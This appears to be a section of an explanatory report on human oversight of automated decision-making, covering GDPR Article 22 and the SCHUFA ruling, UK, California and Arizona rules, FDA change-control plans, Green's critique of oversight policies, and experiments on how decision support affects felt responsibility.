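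CEN and CENELEC (2025), which write European standards, decided to save time by letting AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. They will then address the comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults already pointed out. In the meantime, organisations can use national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

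### When a person counts as involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

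Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee sign off each decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for her. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore couldn't avoid Article 22 just because someone at the bank formally made the decision.

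An agreement rate can't settle whether staff rely "strongly" on a score. If a bank's staff follow the score in 95 per cent of cases, they may be deferring to it, or the score may be good. The bank could find out by planting some wrong scores and checking whether staff follow them as often as the others. The EDPS recommends treating a system as automated by default when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations, although it offers this as practical advice, not as a reading of the law.

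The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act allows more of these decisions than before, provided people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act gives little detail on what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can issue regulations on this.

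The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology are more specific. A human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a business meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

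This is a better test than checking for a signature, but it covers the reviewer's position and conduct, not her results. The physicians in the heart-sound trial would probably have met all three conditions, yet they accepted 42 per cent of the wrong recommendations in the last set.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, is a narrower rule for health insurance. It requires a medical director to review a case personally before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Software can still approve requests by itself.

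Reviewing only refusals limits the harm that a bad override can do. The medical director might leave a wrongful refusal in place, or approve a treatment the patient doesn't need, but she can't turn a correct approval into a refusal. The benefits agency could copy the rule if it considered wrongful refusals much worse than overpayments. But HB 2175 sets no minimum time for a review, so it doesn't by itself prevent hurried reviews.

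Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act both take too simple a view of human involvement. They distinguish three arrangements using a model from the mathematics of computation, in which a machine can query an outside source of answers. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the machine or let it finish, like a driver who accepts or rejects a single suggested route. In "endpoint action", the machine does its work and the person then makes the final choice, such as picking one of several routes. In "involved interaction", the machine queries the person repeatedly, and the answers shape what it does next.

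Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety. It also makes the process easier to explain, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, but responsibility becomes harder to assign when person and machine have shaped the result together. Their mathematics shows what a person could contribute but doesn't measure how well she would do it, and every extra question is another opportunity for human error. For a regulator, the classification is useful mainly because it helps identify a caseworker whose answers can change only whether the process stops.

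### Approving changes in advance

Rules about human involvement don't settle what should happen when a system changes itself, but US medical device law offers a model. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without asking again.

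The FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts. The first describes the planned changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how users will receive it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

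A plan for the benefits agency might let the software learn new payslip layouts but not change how it treats irregular incomes. Each new version would have to get 300 independently decided claims right. If it made no errors, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that the version's error rate was below 1 per cent.

The plan would also have to limit repeated attempts at the test. A version that is wrong on 1 per cent of claims has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the software produced a new version of that quality every week, and each was tested on fresh claims, the chance that at least one passed within a year would be about 93 per cent. Approval in advance means the regulator doesn't have to consider every change separately, but each version still needs the same amount of evidence.

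The AI Act has a similar mechanism. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified at the start don't require a new assessment, but the provider has to describe them in the instructions. The Act prescribes testing in far less detail than the FDA does, so much will depend on what assessors accept.

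*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a related rule for American government agencies, which is not current law. These agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Under the proposal, a "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that in effect amend the rule an agency applies. The agency would then have to go through a new legal process, as it would if officials had rewritten the rule. An update that read payslips more accurately would presumably not qualify, but one that began refusing people with irregular incomes might. The proposal would also have agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring, and have courts check whether the agency had audited the system properly.

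### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks that many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. The system then goes into use with the flaw unfixed, and frontline staff take the blame for its mistakes.

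Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

His first criticism is too strong as a general rule, since one in ten of the bail judges beat the algorithm and Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many faulty scores. But the other judges did worse than the algorithm, so it is reasonable to demand proof.

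The EDPS reaches a similar diagnosis through 12 mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions it was designed for, and that it will hand over unusual cases. Seven concern how people and machines work together:

- automation doesn't influence human judgement
- a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it
- operators have the authority to decide
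- people and machines do better in combination
- operators have adequate means to override
- explanations improve oversight
- oversight can make up for a system's defects

The last three concern the operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

Poland's public employment service shows how a formal power to override can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

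Explanations can also lead people to make worse decisions. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation.

The assumption that oversight can make up for defects comes closest to Green's second criticism. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its makers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes.

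The EDPS wants to improve oversight by giving operators enough time, decent working conditions and protection from reprisals, whereas Green would stop an agency from relying on oversight until it had shown that the oversight worked. The AI Act falls short of Green's standard. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to notify the authorities of the results. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures, but it doesn't have to include evidence that they work.

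The benefits agency could produce such evidence from the background trial described earlier, if caseworkers also reviewed the software's decisions. But the trial would delay any improvement. If unaided caseworkers made 1,500 errors a month and software with caseworker review left 850, each month of the trial would mean 650 avoidable errors. However, the agency can't know the second figure until it has done the trial. It would also have to repeat the trial after major changes to the software or the staff.

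### Dignity and accountability

Green's argument concerns oversight as a way to prevent bad decisions, but some defenders of human review value it for other reasons. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which Chiodo and colleagues cite, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several roles a person might play besides correcting errors, including protecting people's dignity and giving them someone to hold accountable.

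According to the dignity argument, someone who loses her income should be able to explain herself to a person who can understand her and change the outcome, and this has value even if the decision stays the same. The argument supports a right to a hearing much better than it supports checking every case, because a claimant gains no dignity from a caseworker who clicks "approve" on a refusal without contacting her. Checking every case can also add errors. In the earlier example, adding universal review to the self-correcting software raised errors from 445 to 656 a month. The agency could instead offer a conversation to anyone facing a refusal, which would respect the claimant and might reveal facts that the software lacked.

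The accountability argument is that a person can give reasons and answer for a decision, whereas software can't. This argument holds only if the person meets Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. Otherwise the organisation can blame that person, but nobody is accountable for the decision.

The anthropologist Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly take the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the operator can keep a faulty system in use, because everyone believes they have found the cause.

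The EDPS describes a case that partly fits. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge the company. Her guilt doesn't excuse the design, because Uber had given her a job at which people predictably fail.

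### How decision support changes felt responsibility

Helping an overseer choose well can also reduce what she is responsible for. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

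Participants with a single option made better decisions than the others, as expected, because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies. They also felt less responsible for crashes, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of what happened. Participants with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. The support therefore improved decisions only when it left participants no real choice. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone.

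In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants rated their responsibility immediately afterwards, and those with several options felt more responsible than those with one. Their ratings may also reflect earlier crashes that they could have avoided, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having options. Still, it suggests that people can feel responsible because they had a choice, even when no option would have helped. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" for this reason.

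The participants were not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake. The paper's summary also reports that restricting choice did not change how responsible people thought the AI was, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

The AI Act places its duties and fines on "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. A caseworker employed by an agency is not an operator, so the agency would have to answer for inadequate oversight. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 stops the agency from disciplining her for approving a bad decision that she had two minutes to read.
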